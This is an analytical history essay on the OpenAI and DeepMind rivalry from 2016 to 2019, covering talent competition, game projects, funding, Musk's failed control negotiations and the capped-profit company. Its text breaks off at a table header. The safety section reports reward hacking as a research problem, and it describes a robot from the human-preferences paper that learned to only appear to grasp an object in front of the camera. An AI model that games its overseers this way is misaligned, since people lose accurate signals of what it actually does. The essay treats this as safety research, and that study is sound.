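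Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team, left to run AI at Tesla, which needed the same skills and could offer stock. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla, had co-founded OpenAI and was still its co-chair. He had told OpenAI's staff that recruiting the best people was their most important task.

By then the founders were less confident that a mission and borrowed stock would be enough to attract researchers. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that OpenAI was short of smart people to try out ideas, and he wanted to grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. The founders decided they needed a for-profit company partly to attract top talent, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). In a September 2017 email printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two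 or three years had been driving their own decisions.

### A race, or a tight labour market?

OpenAI clearly responded to DeepMind. In an email that day, Altman proposed the raises because of DeepMind's reported plan, and Musk named DeepMind again when he told Brockman to pay more. So OpenAI spent more because of its rival, which meets the second test for a race as well as the first. The extra spending was modest. Musk's launch-day email went to eight people, and $100,000 each would come to $800,000 a year, about 7 percent of what OpenAI spent in 2016.

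The case that DeepMind was racing OpenAI is much weaker. Google made Sutskever a very high offer, but he already worked there, and Google would probably have fought to keep him from leaving for Facebook too. DeepMind's staff costs more than doubled in 2016, to £104.7 million, according to Quartz. The increase, about $79 million, was eleven times OpenAI's entire staff costs, so competition with OpenAI can explain only a small part of it.

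By January 2014 Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, was comparing researchers' pay to the seven-figure salaries of some first-year professional quarterbacks. The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016) reported a sharp rise in the share of deep-learning papers with at least one author from a company. Both are better explained by an industry-wide shortage of experts than by a contest between two laboratories. OpenAI was bidding for researchers in that market and was unusually afraid of one competitor, while DeepMind was mostly trying to hire and keep good people, as it had been since 2013.

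Competition for staff also speeds up research less than its cost suggests. Goodfellow's moves from Google to OpenAI and back did not change the number of researchers in the field, so they could speed up progress only if he did better work in one place than the other. High salaries may have had a larger effect by drawing more students into AI, but Google, Facebook and the other large companies were responsible for most of that.

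## Did the rivalry change what the laboratories built, published and did about safety?

OpenAI's founders often compared themselves with DeepMind between 2016 and 2018, and at least once this affected what they published. DeepMind's research shows hardly any sign of a response to OpenAI. Both laboratories kept publishing a great deal, and some researchers from each worked together on safety.

### Musk's deadline

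In an email in February 2016, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would pass 10 percent within two or three years, and told the other founders to give OpenAI "a high sense of urgency". He wanted a result within six to nine months, though it did not have to be a "whopper breakthrough". Three weeks earlier, DeepMind had reported in the journal *Nature* that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player, a feat many experts had thought was about ten years away. The published part of Musk's email doesn't mention Go, but three days later he wrote that DeepMind was "obviously making major progress".

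Musk was clearly responding to a rival, but it is harder to show that anyone worked faster as a result. Sutskever replied the same morning that OpenAI would have a "conventionally significant result" in that time because its people were very good, but that anything that changed the field would be riskier and take longer. He did not propose bringing any project forward. OpenAI's most visible releases that year were tools for other researchers. It released Gym, a toolkit for training and comparing AI systems, in April, and Universe, a much larger platform, in December, about two weeks after Musk's nine months ran out.

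### Go and Dota

Both laboratories relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward such as a game score, and adjusts itself to make successful actions more likely. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this with a search through possible moves. One neural network, trained first on human games and then on games against itself, suggested promising moves. A second network estimated who was winning, so the program did not have to play every line of moves to the end. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one.

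Its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, used no human games. Given only the rules, it learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, it won 28 and drew the rest.

DeepMind cannot have built AlphaGo in response to OpenAI, because AlphaGo won its first match against a professional in October 2015, two months before OpenAI launched. AlphaZero continued the same line of work, and no released document connects it with OpenAI.

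OpenAI's main game was Dota 2, an online battle game in which two teams of five fight in real time and see only part of the map. OpenAI started with a simpler one-on-one version, and its program also learned by playing against itself. Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that this method always gives the program an opponent of exactly the right strength, so it can keep improving without anyone designing harder tasks. By July the program could beat a tester ranked in the top 30 in North America, but people could still defeat it by playing strangely. A week later Sutskever reported that this no longer worked.

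On August 11, 2017, OpenAI's program beat the professional Dota 2 player Danylo "Dendi" Ishutin twice in a row at the game's annual tournament, according to Morris (2017). Musk tweeted that Dota was "vastly more complex than traditional board games like chess & Go", an obvious comparison with DeepMind. The description fit the full game, which has hidden information and far more possible actions, but the program had played only a short duel with a single character.

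In 2018 TechCentral reported that OpenAI's software could beat teams of skilled people at the five-player version of the game, and thought this put OpenAI ahead of other researchers in games of this kind. In April 2019 the system, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions in two straight games. OpenAI (2019) noted in its announcement that before that, both OpenAI Five and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, had beaten good professionals in private but lost when they played live.

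As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI's choice of Dota had little to do with DeepMind. According to Synced (2018), OpenAI's researchers surveyed games on the streaming site Twitch and the online store Steam before choosing one. Brockman testified in May 2026 that Dota had been his idea, according to the trial coverage by Lopatto and Lawler (2026). There was also a technical reason to use games. In testimony reported in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella called them closed worlds with a clear objective and reward, and mentioned that Hassabis had been a game developer.

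DeepMind affected what OpenAI published about Dota. Brockman testified that OpenAI decided not to release its code partly because DeepMind had nothing to show yet on a different game. That game was presumably StarCraft II, which DeepMind had announced as a research project in November 2016. OpenAI's founders had promised to share its work, but the laboratory was holding some of it back, partly to stay ahead.

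Brockman gave this account almost nine years later, at a trial where OpenAI stood to benefit from showing that secrecy had begun while Musk was still there. He also testified that open-sourcing was "not a topic of conversation" in Musk's time, according to Slashdot's *Brockman Rebuts Musk's Take On Startup's History, Recounts Secret Work For Tesla*. That is hard to believe, because Musk, Sutskever and Brockman had all emailed about how open OpenAI should be in early 2016. His account of the Dota code is still plausible, since it does not make OpenAI look especially good.

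### Two releases on the same day

On December 5, 2016, both laboratories released training environments, which are simulated worlds or tasks in which a program can practise. This looks like the strongest case of direct competition between them, because the products were similar and came out on the same day.

DeepMind released DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional world that an AI program views from a floating orb. Its tasks included collecting fruit, finding a way through mazes and playing laser tag. Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016) argued in *Open-sourcing DeepMind Lab* that intelligence might be easier to develop in such a world than in a flat game like *Space Invaders*, because animals evolved in rich physical surroundings.

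OpenAI's platform, *Universe* (2016), emphasised variety. It let a program use a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse, so any game or website could in principle become a task. The first release had a thousand environments, though most were simple browser games and only about 100 of those came with automatic scoring. OpenAI wanted to train one program on many tasks until it could quickly learn an unfamiliar one. It contrasted this goal with AlphaGo, which could beat anyone at Go but could not learn another board game from an explanation of the rules.

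Both platforms addressed a real weakness. A neural network could learn to find its way through a maze but get completely lost if the maze's colour changed, as the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo told Scientific American (2016). Neither platform solved the problem. Universe was hard to use for research, and OpenAI later replaced it with a simpler package of games.

In the Daily Herald's *Google DeepMind makes AI platform available to public*, Legg denied that competition with OpenAI had prompted DeepMind to release its platform, DeepMind Lab. He said that the field had always been open and that DeepMind published about 100 papers a year. But he claimed that DeepMind Lab was better than the alternatives, and said of other researchers, "They can try to beat our results if they want."

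The circumstances support Legg's denial, though he would probably have denied it in any case. DeepMind had used the software internally for some time under the name Labyrinth, and OpenAI had needed months to build Universe and get permission from games companies, so neither could have put its platform together in response to the other's announcement. The field's main conference opened in Barcelona that day, which is enough to explain the timing. OpenAI's release of Gym in April may have made DeepMind more willing to share its own software, but no document shows this.

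In *Import AI*, a newsletter he wrote while working at OpenAI, Clark (2016) called environments and computation "AI's new strategic battleground". He thought laboratories now needed many rich environments more than they needed fixed datasets. He was describing competition across the industry, and his examples included Facebook's tools for StarCraft and Microsoft's use of *Minecraft* as well as DeepMind's work. The competition was fairly friendly. Clark wrote "hooray!" about DeepMind's plan to release its code, Microsoft was preparing to make its *Minecraft* platform available through Universe, and MIT Technology Review noted that DeepMind Lab could be added too.

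### Brockman's list of achievements

On January 31, 2018, Karpathy, who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk a count of the papers submitted to ICLR, a leading deep learning conference. Google had 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had between 20 and 30 each. Karpathy warned that this was an imperfect measure, since companies differ in how much they care about papers. Forty-two minutes later, Musk told OpenAI's other founders that they were on a path of certain failure and needed "immediate and dramatic action".

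Brockman answered that night. He wrote that OpenAI did not encourage paper writing and that people should judge it by what it had achieved with its resources. In his view the past five years had produced two major demonstrations of working systems, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's one-player Dota program. He also listed eight breakthroughs that were popular among specialists:

| Breakthrough | What it did | Where the work took place |
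|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Won the 2012 ImageNet contest | University of Toronto (Sutskever was one of its creators) |
| DQN | Learned Atari games from the screen | DeepMind |
| Variational autoencoder | Learned compact descriptions of data and generated new examples | University (Diederik Kingma, later at OpenAI) |
| Generative adversarial network | Trained one network to make images and another to spot fakes | University (Goodfellow, later at OpenAI, then Google) |
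| Neural machine translation | Translated whole sentences with a neural network | Google (Sutskever) |
| WaveNet | Generated realistic speech | DeepMind |
| Progressive GAN | Generated sharp images of faces | Nvidia |
| Unsupervised translation | Learned to translate without matched pairs of sentences | Facebook |

None of the eight breakthroughs came from OpenAI, and its claim to three of them was that it had later hired somebody involved. Brockman still concluded that OpenAI compared well. He was answering a co-founder who had just called the laboratory a failure, so he had a strong reason to present its record favourably.

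OpenAI compares better with DeepMind if only the two years in which both laboratories existed are counted. In that time DeepMind produced WaveNet and AlphaZero, and OpenAI produced the Dota program. OpenAI's budget in 2017 was about one-fifteenth of DeepMind's, so this was a respectable result for the money. It suggests that Google's 83 papers and its spending were a poor guide to how far ahead DeepMind was, and that Musk may have been too alarmed by them.

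### Sharing methods

In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles. The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. If a program changes its behaviour too much after a few lucky trials, it can lose skills it already has. PPO prevents this by limiting each change. In its usual form, it removes the incentive to make an action more than about 20 percent more likely in a single round of learning. DeepMind used an older version of PPO and said so in its paper.

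The two laboratories were making each other's research easier, mostly without meaning to. OpenAI had published a method that it would later use to train OpenAI Five, and DeepMind, its main rival, had started using it almost immediately. Sutskever listed this among the week's progress, so he evidently took it as a compliment. In a race as defined earlier, it would have been bad news. In January 2018, Brockman cited AlphaGo as evidence that OpenAI's plan to train programs by having them compete with one another would work.

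But OpenAI was already becoming less open. In its April 2018 Charter, it said it still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this. The Dota code suggests that competition was another reason, though the Charter does not mention it. The first well-known case of OpenAI withholding a system for safety reasons came in February 2019, when it delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2. Altman has since called that worry misplaced.

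### Working together on safety

Researchers from the rival camps began writing about safety together within months of OpenAI's launch. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. Most of them worked at Google Brain or at universities, and one, Schulman, was at OpenAI. The paper set out five problems, often using a cleaning robot as the example. The robot should not knock over a vase to cross the room faster (side effects), or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it (reward hacking). It should also behave well when people cannot check everything it does, avoid dangerous experiments such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, and cope with surroundings that differ from those it trained in. Amodei moved to OpenAI later that year.

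DeepMind and OpenAI worked together directly on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published in June 2017 by Paul Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI, Jan Leike and Legg of DeepMind, and two others. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but many goals are hard to write down as a score. The researchers wanted a program to learn the goal from people's judgements instead. Their method has three steps, which run at the same time:

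1. The program tries to do the task, and a person watches pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picks the better one of each pair.
2. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign scores that agree with those choices.
3. The program learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to get a high score from the reward predictor.

The second step turns comparisons into numbers. If the predicted rewards in clip A add up to R_A and those in clip B to R_B, the predictor assumes that a person will prefer A with this probability:

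P(A preferred) = e^(R_A) ÷ (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If the two clips have equal total scores, the predicted probability that a person will choose clip A is 50 percent. If clip A's total is one point higher, the probability is 73 percent. When a person's choice differs from the prediction, the predictor adjusts its scores to make that choice more probable.

The method needed little human effort. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. For a set of simpler robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons gave results close to those from training with the true reward. The researchers used 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games. In several games, the program did worse than when it learned from the real score, but it did better in the racing game *Enduro*, because people rewarded it for getting close to other cars before it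 could overtake them. In all of these tests, people judged less than 1 percent of what the program did.

In one failure, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping it. The method teaches a program to satisfy the people watching, so it works only as long as they can see what the program is doing.

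This paper is good evidence that the laboratories were not cutting corners on safety to beat each other, since a founder of DeepMind developed and published a safety method with OpenAI's staff. The evidence is limited, though, because a few researchers can cooperate while their employers compete on everything else. The method also had uses beyond safety, and OpenAI later used a version of it to turn its language models into ChatGPT, which set off much more intense competition with Google.

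### The Partnership on AI

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that would study good practice in AI and discuss it with the public. Suleyman was one of its first two chairs. This looked like cooperation, and it extended to OpenAI when Amodei joined the board in January 2017.

Brockman, however, wrote in an email of January 31, 2018 that Hassabis had originally created the Partnership "to steal OpenAI's thunder". He made the remark while suggesting the Partnership's head as a possible director of OpenAI. OpenAI blacked out the whole list of candidates when it posted the email in December 2024, but the remark became public in the court documents.

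If Brockman was right, the Partnership was DeepMind's most deliberate response to OpenAI in these years. OpenAI had said it would develop AI for everyone's benefit, and nine months later the large companies had an organisation that made much the same claim for them. But Brockman gave no evidence, and he was writing more than a year later to a man who already thought badly of Hassabis. Hassabis could not have created the Partnership alone, and IBM and Facebook had no obvious interest in upstaging a small nonprofit. Suleyman had been pushing for outside oversight since before OpenAI existed, and DeepMind's own ethics board had failed the previous summer. The Partnership was probably a sincere attempt at cooperation that also gave its members good publicity. Brockman himself thought the Partnership's head would bring OpenAI credibility.

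### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) said OpenAI was telling the public that it was "all-in on AGI". But OpenAI also feared that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it made an unusual promise in the Charter. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

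The reasoning is sound. It resembles Hassabis's case for a single careful project, except that OpenAI would accept such a project only at the end. Brockman had written in January that OpenAI was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He put this under the heading of moral high ground, which he called OpenAI's biggest tool. The promise may well have been sincere, but the founders also expected a reputation for caution to help them compete, so the rivalry probably gave OpenAI a reason to do more about safety.

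The commitment was weak. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, and the most likely rival was DeepMind. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk that they, too, worried Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it seems unlikely that they would have assigned their staff to help him seven months later. It was also hard to judge when the commitment should take effect, because laboratories keep their best results private and experts disagree widely about how near AGI is. Musk and Sutskever had disagreed about DeepMind's chances two years earlier, while working on the same project.

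The promise also did not cover the most dangerous case, in which two laboratories are level. Both then have the strongest reason to rush, and each can believe that it is ahead, but the promise applied only if somebody else was about to reach AGI "before we do". Until a rival was that close, the Charter gave OpenAI a reason to compete, because OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence. Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the promise, and no other laboratory made the same one.

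When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, it said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. Years later, it still cited the Charter's clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The Charter remained on OpenAI's website in 2026, but Altman (2026) left the promise out of *Our principles*, where he expected only periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts".

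### How much DeepMind noticed

OpenAI followed DeepMind far more closely than DeepMind followed OpenAI. Musk set a deadline because of DeepMind, Brockman measured OpenAI's record against DeepMind's, and Sutskever tried to estimate how many GPUs DeepMind had per researcher. The evidence from DeepMind's side is the effort to keep Sutskever, a disputed story about the Partnership, and a denial from Legg. Most of DeepMind's emails from these years are unpublished, but its main projects are public. They would probably have looked much the same if OpenAI had never existed, because DeepMind was working on Go before OpenAI launched and had chosen StarCraft before OpenAI had shown any Dota results.

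On this evidence, OpenAI was trying to catch up with DeepMind, but the two were not in a race in the sense used here. OpenAI responded to its rival, though there is only weak evidence that it did its research faster because of DeepMind. Nobody has produced a case from 2016 to 2018 in which either laboratory skipped a safety precaution to get ahead, but their programs mostly played games, so there were few precautions to skip.

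According to the *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Hassabis and his colleagues at DeepMind dismissed OpenAI's work as engineering, "all brute force and no intelligence". Sutskever, by contrast, loved that OpenAI respected its engineers. A laboratory that felt it was in a race would have looked harder at its competitor's results from larger experiments. The reviewer thinks DeepMind underestimated the value of scale in about 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result.

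## When did lack of money begin to limit OpenAI?

In the summer of 2017, OpenAI could still pay for its current work, but its founders realised that the compute they would soon need would cost far more than donors were likely to give. By January 2018, the lack of money was affecting hiring. Musk had stopped his regular donations, and the founders had failed to agree on a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI launched such a company in March 2019.

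### Why a competitive cluster became so much larger

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit before the founders discussed these costs. In 2016 he wrote to a colleague at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because DeepMind was moving very fast, according to *Musk v. Altman* (2026), in which Chaedrol's Washington Horizon summarizes Ars Technica's trial coverage.

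Sutskever gave the technical reason in an update to Musk on June 12, 2017, which OpenAI published in 2024. A laboratory can use a cluster (many connected processors) to run many experiments at once or one big experiment quickly. Sutskever thought that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and until recently clusters had not helped with that. Google could run far more experiments than a university, but each was about the same size as a university's, so a university could still compete.

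Then several groups learned to train one neural network on hundreds of GPUs. Each GPU works through a different share of the examples and calculates how the weights should change. After every batch, the GPUs combine their results and update the network, so the cluster needs very fast connections as well as more chips. Sutskever cited a Facebook paper in which training sped up almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to 256.

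He also thought a useful experiment could last only so long. Breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If training took longer, researchers lost track of what they were testing, and if it took less time, they used a bigger model. The largest useful experiment on one machine was therefore one it could finish in ten days. A laboratory that could combine 100 machines could run an experiment 100 times larger in the same ten days. A single machine would need almost three years to run that experiment.

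Sutskever concluded that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to be competitive. OpenAI's one-on-one Dota program already used more than 1,000 processor cores in every experiment, and he expected experiments on the five-player game to be at least ten times as large. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within a month or two. Musk replied the next morning that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

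Sixteen months earlier, Sutskever had told Musk that computing clusters mattered less than ideas. He still thought several key ideas were missing, but he now expected researchers to find them if they had enough hardware, much as physicists would learn how the universe works with a big enough particle accelerator. He was extrapolating from only about five years of results.

### From $18 million to $10 billion

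On July 12 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a longer email, "The business of building AGI", in which he estimated how many GPUs the competition had.

| Laboratory | GPUs, as Sutskever estimated them in July 2017 |
|---|---|
| Google Brain | About 100,000 |
| Facebook's AI laboratory | 15,000 to 20,000 |
| DeepMind | 50 per researcher for some work, plus 5,000 rented from Google Brain for AlphaGo |
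| OpenAI | 600, with a target of 5,000 |

Sutskever's figures for other laboratories are an outsider's guesses, though as a former Google employee he may have been well informed. If they are roughly right, Google Brain had more than 160 GPUs for each one at OpenAI. Even the target of 5,000 would only have matched what DeepMind rented for a single project. Sutskever had heard that DeepMind had shortages too, because heavy use by Google Brain used up its quotas, but DeepMind's researchers were waiting for machines that their parent company already owned.

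The larger cluster would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. The total was about 60 percent of OpenAI's spending for all of 2017, a large but not impossible amount. After a meeting with Musk on July 13, Brockman reported that Musk had told them to do what they needed to do about GPUs.

OpenAI's main problem was paying for its later years. Sutskever expected spending on hardware to grow exponentially, and he believed OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. At the rate donors gave in 2017, OpenAI would have needed 300 years to collect $10 billion.

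The published emails don't explain how he arrived at $10 billion. He expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, so each dollar would eventually buy at least 10,000 times as much compute. Chips improved far more slowly, so laboratories had to buy many more of them. He was also too optimistic about robotics, which he thought researchers would completely solve within three years. But these forecasts help explain the founders' hurry. Sutskever thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment with the right algorithm might have a real chance of producing AGI. Anyone who believed that had to settle quickly who would pay for the work and who would control it.

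In its March 2024 account, OpenAI wrote that the founders realised in early 2017 that they needed "billions of dollars per year". The emails from that summer give lower figures. Sutskever asked for less than $20 million immediately and estimated the total at less than $10 billion. OpenAI was defending its restructuring when it published the larger figure, though the founders may have discussed such sums in person.

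Sutskever also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He wrote that a new chip design could put OpenAI almost level with Google, and that exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras could put it far ahead. This is good evidence that OpenAI's plans to spend more were partly a response to Google. The founders considered a merger with Cerebras, and on July 13 their discussion of it with Musk turned to OpenAI's legal structure. According to Brockman's messages that evening, Musk said that being a nonprofit had definitely been the right choice early on but might not be now. Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

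### Negotiating a for-profit company

Eight days later, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested that it might be another reason to change course. Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company for AI research and hardware in 2018, and later become a government project. On August 11, the night OpenAI's program beat a Dota professional, Musk called the win "the triggering event" and wrote that it was time for the next step.

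The founders agreed that they needed a company but not on who should control it. In late August Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, sent him a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They hoped to raise much more than $100 million at the start, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much. They also insisted on an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk answered that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company.

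Musk set out his own terms in an email on September 13. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three board seats, and Musk, as the main investor, could appoint four directors. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. With 16 members, his four seats would be 25 percent of the board, which he called his minimum comfort level. Zilis had told Brockman that Musk was fairly firm about owning 50 to 60 percent of the shares. Musk also wanted to be chief executive, and his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose on September 15.

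Under Musk's proposal, the board could add a member only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could block a candidate. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board small and preserved his majority. The other founders could also have blocked candidates, but had less reason to. Musk may not have intended the rule to protect his majority, since he wrote the email after midnight and said he was "super tired".

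On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended now. They offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire if that would let them keep working with him. In the same email they told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and that his stated reasons had changed. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He said he would not fund OpenAI again until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for them to create a startup.

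Musk's quarterly gifts had ended in May. OpenAI avoided a crisis because another wealthy donor, Reid Hoffman, by its account gave money to cover salaries and operations in the meantime. OpenAI doesn't say how much he gave.

### Who walked away from whom?

Musk says the others went back on a deal. Bloomberg reported that he told the jury his majority stake was supposed to shrink quickly as new investors joined. He called the other founders' objections "somewhat disingenuous" and said they really wanted to own as much of the company as possible. On the stand he accused OpenAI's leaders of "looting the nonprofit", according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand*.

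Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. When the others asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also thought Musk's division of the shares undervalued Brockman's and Sutskever's work. OpenAI's 2026 account adds that Musk said he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it in the past, and that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars.

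The documents from 2017 support OpenAI's position that Musk was not defending the nonprofit when the talks collapsed. He had proposed terms for a for-profit company and had one registered, and he returned to the nonprofit as an alternative only after the others objected to his control. But he was right that the others had reopened terms they had nearly accepted, and Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of getting rich had influenced them.

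Musk has a stronger case about the following weeks. On September 22 Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to give some guarantee. In early October Musk asked for two more board seats, a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit each other's staff. According to OpenAI, the two men considered these terms but never accepted them. By November 6 Brockman wrote in his journal that they truly wanted the for-profit. He added that Musk could correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end", because they still wanted the company, just without him.

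OpenAI points out that Brockman and Sutskever refused Musk's terms because they did not want to promise something they might not do. The same entry supports this, since Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit if they might abandon it three months later. He also thought that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". On this evidence, they did not lie outright to Musk but let him believe they were more attached to the nonprofit than they were. Both sides wanted a company, and they split mainly over who would control it.

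### Looking for donors, and then for buyers of tokens

Brockman's journal is also the best evidence on when lack of money began to limit OpenAI. On November 6 he estimated that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He had no reason to mislead himself about this. OpenAI spent about a third of his maximum.

The founders decided to try fundraising as a nonprofit for a while. In September, Brockman and Sutskever had thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Musk was even less hopeful. According to Brockman's notes, Musk said he had not expected to provide 70 percent of the cash, that Bill Gates had not even stopped by the office, and that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion figure. Donations the next year matched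 Altman's estimate.

By mid-January 2018 the founders had a more unusual plan, which was to raise $10 billion through an initial coin offering (ICO), in which an organisation sells newly created digital tokens to the public. OpenAI's tokens would apparently have been a way to buy compute in advance. OpenAI says that Musk agreed to the plan and told the other founders they had solved the long-term funding problem. Some safety staff worried about unintended effects. On January 31 Musk withdrew his support because he thought the ICO would cause "a massive loss of credibility". The others had also lost enthusiasm by then.

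Brockman wrote to Musk the same night that their conversations had shown some appetite for donations but a "very large appetite for investments". He said OpenAI was losing people almost only over pay and was ready to grow massively if it had the resources. He wanted 300 staff by the end of 2019 and 900 by the end of 2020. He was pitching to a wealthy donor, so he had reason to present money as the only obstacle. But OpenAI's later fundraising shortfall fits what he wrote, and money seems to have begun limiting hiring at about this time. Brockman also promised in the email to "try our best to remain a non-profit", although he had written otherwise in his journal in November.

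### Would open research help Google for free?

Karpathy wrote to Musk from Tesla an hour after Brockman did. He argued that OpenAI's approach might be making things worse:

1. Compute, data and infrastructure drive progress in AI, while the core algorithms have changed little since the 1990s.
2. Anyone can copy an algorithm from a published paper almost immediately, but a new algorithm achieves little without scale.
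3. Google has the scale, and OpenAI cannot reach it with its present funding.
4. So if OpenAI publishes its research, it may be helping Google "for free".

Karpathy put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses, excluding compute, at about $250 million, somewhat more than its accounts show, and noted that Alphabet could easily afford them. The second step of his argument also had some support, since DeepMind had used OpenAI's PPO algorithm almost as soon as it came out. But OpenAI also used Google's work, building its GPT language models on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Google published far more than OpenAI did, so OpenAI may well have gained more from open research than it gave away. Still, Karpathy was right that OpenAI needed money to use those ideas at full scale.

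He considered turning OpenAI into an ordinary for-profit company, which he thought would attract a lot of investment. But building a product would take years and distract from research, and investors might push it in the wrong directions. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla build a self-driving car within two or three years, and profits from car sales would then pay for AI research. He could not see anything else that might provide capital on Google's scale within a decade.

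Musk forwarded this email to Sutskever and Brockman and called it "exactly right". He thought that even with Tesla's help, OpenAI's chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small, but not zero. Musk and the sender both worked for Tesla, so they had an interest in the conclusion. The plan also relied on a fully self-driving car, which Tesla still did not have two or three years later.

Musk had been suggesting a merger with Tesla since the autumn. According to OpenAI, it would have brought an immediate budget of $1 billion and exponential growth after that, which no donor was offering. The founders turned it down. Their staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Sutskever and Brockman had already objected that a car company's duty to its shareholders conflicted with OpenAI's mission. Lack of money was therefore not an absolute limit in early 2018, since OpenAI could probably have had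 far more by accepting Musk's control.

### Musk leaves

Musk said goodbye to the staff on February 20, 2018. OpenAI told the public that Tesla's growing interest in AI had given him a conflict of interest (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). That was true but omitted most of what had happened. According to OpenAI, Musk told the staff that OpenAI should pursue the path its leaders saw to raising billions of dollars, but that he believed only Tesla could obtain that much funding.

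Altman testified that people at OpenAI wondered how Musk's departure would affect its funding, and whether he might "take a vengeance on us", Bloomberg Government reported. But on December 17, 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. This is hard to reconcile with the nonprofit's very small net assets at the end of that month. Altman was probably counting on investors whose money had not yet arrived. He also mentioned that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft from Google, a rival whose machines OpenAI had been renting.

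Musk answered on December 26 that without a dramatic change, OpenAI had no chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google. He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote.

### The capped-profit company

Since early 2018, Altman had been working on a way to take investment without giving investors unlimited profits. In March that year, Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies were interested, and that Altman was considering limiting returns to 50 times the money invested. When OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, on March 11, 2019, the limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds.

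The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that put OpenAI's Charter ahead of their returns, even if that meant losing some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold shares, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

TechCrunch illustrated the cap with an investment of $10 million, which could return up to $1 billion before any further returns went to the nonprofit. The investor Vinod Khosla's firm put in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI’s original VC bet*, so it bought 5 percent. Its returns were capped at 100 times its investment, or $5 billion. The table assumes that the firm's share stayed at 5 percent, though later investors would have reduced it.

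| Total paid out to investors and other owners | 5 percent share | Khosla's firm keeps | Excess for the nonprofit |
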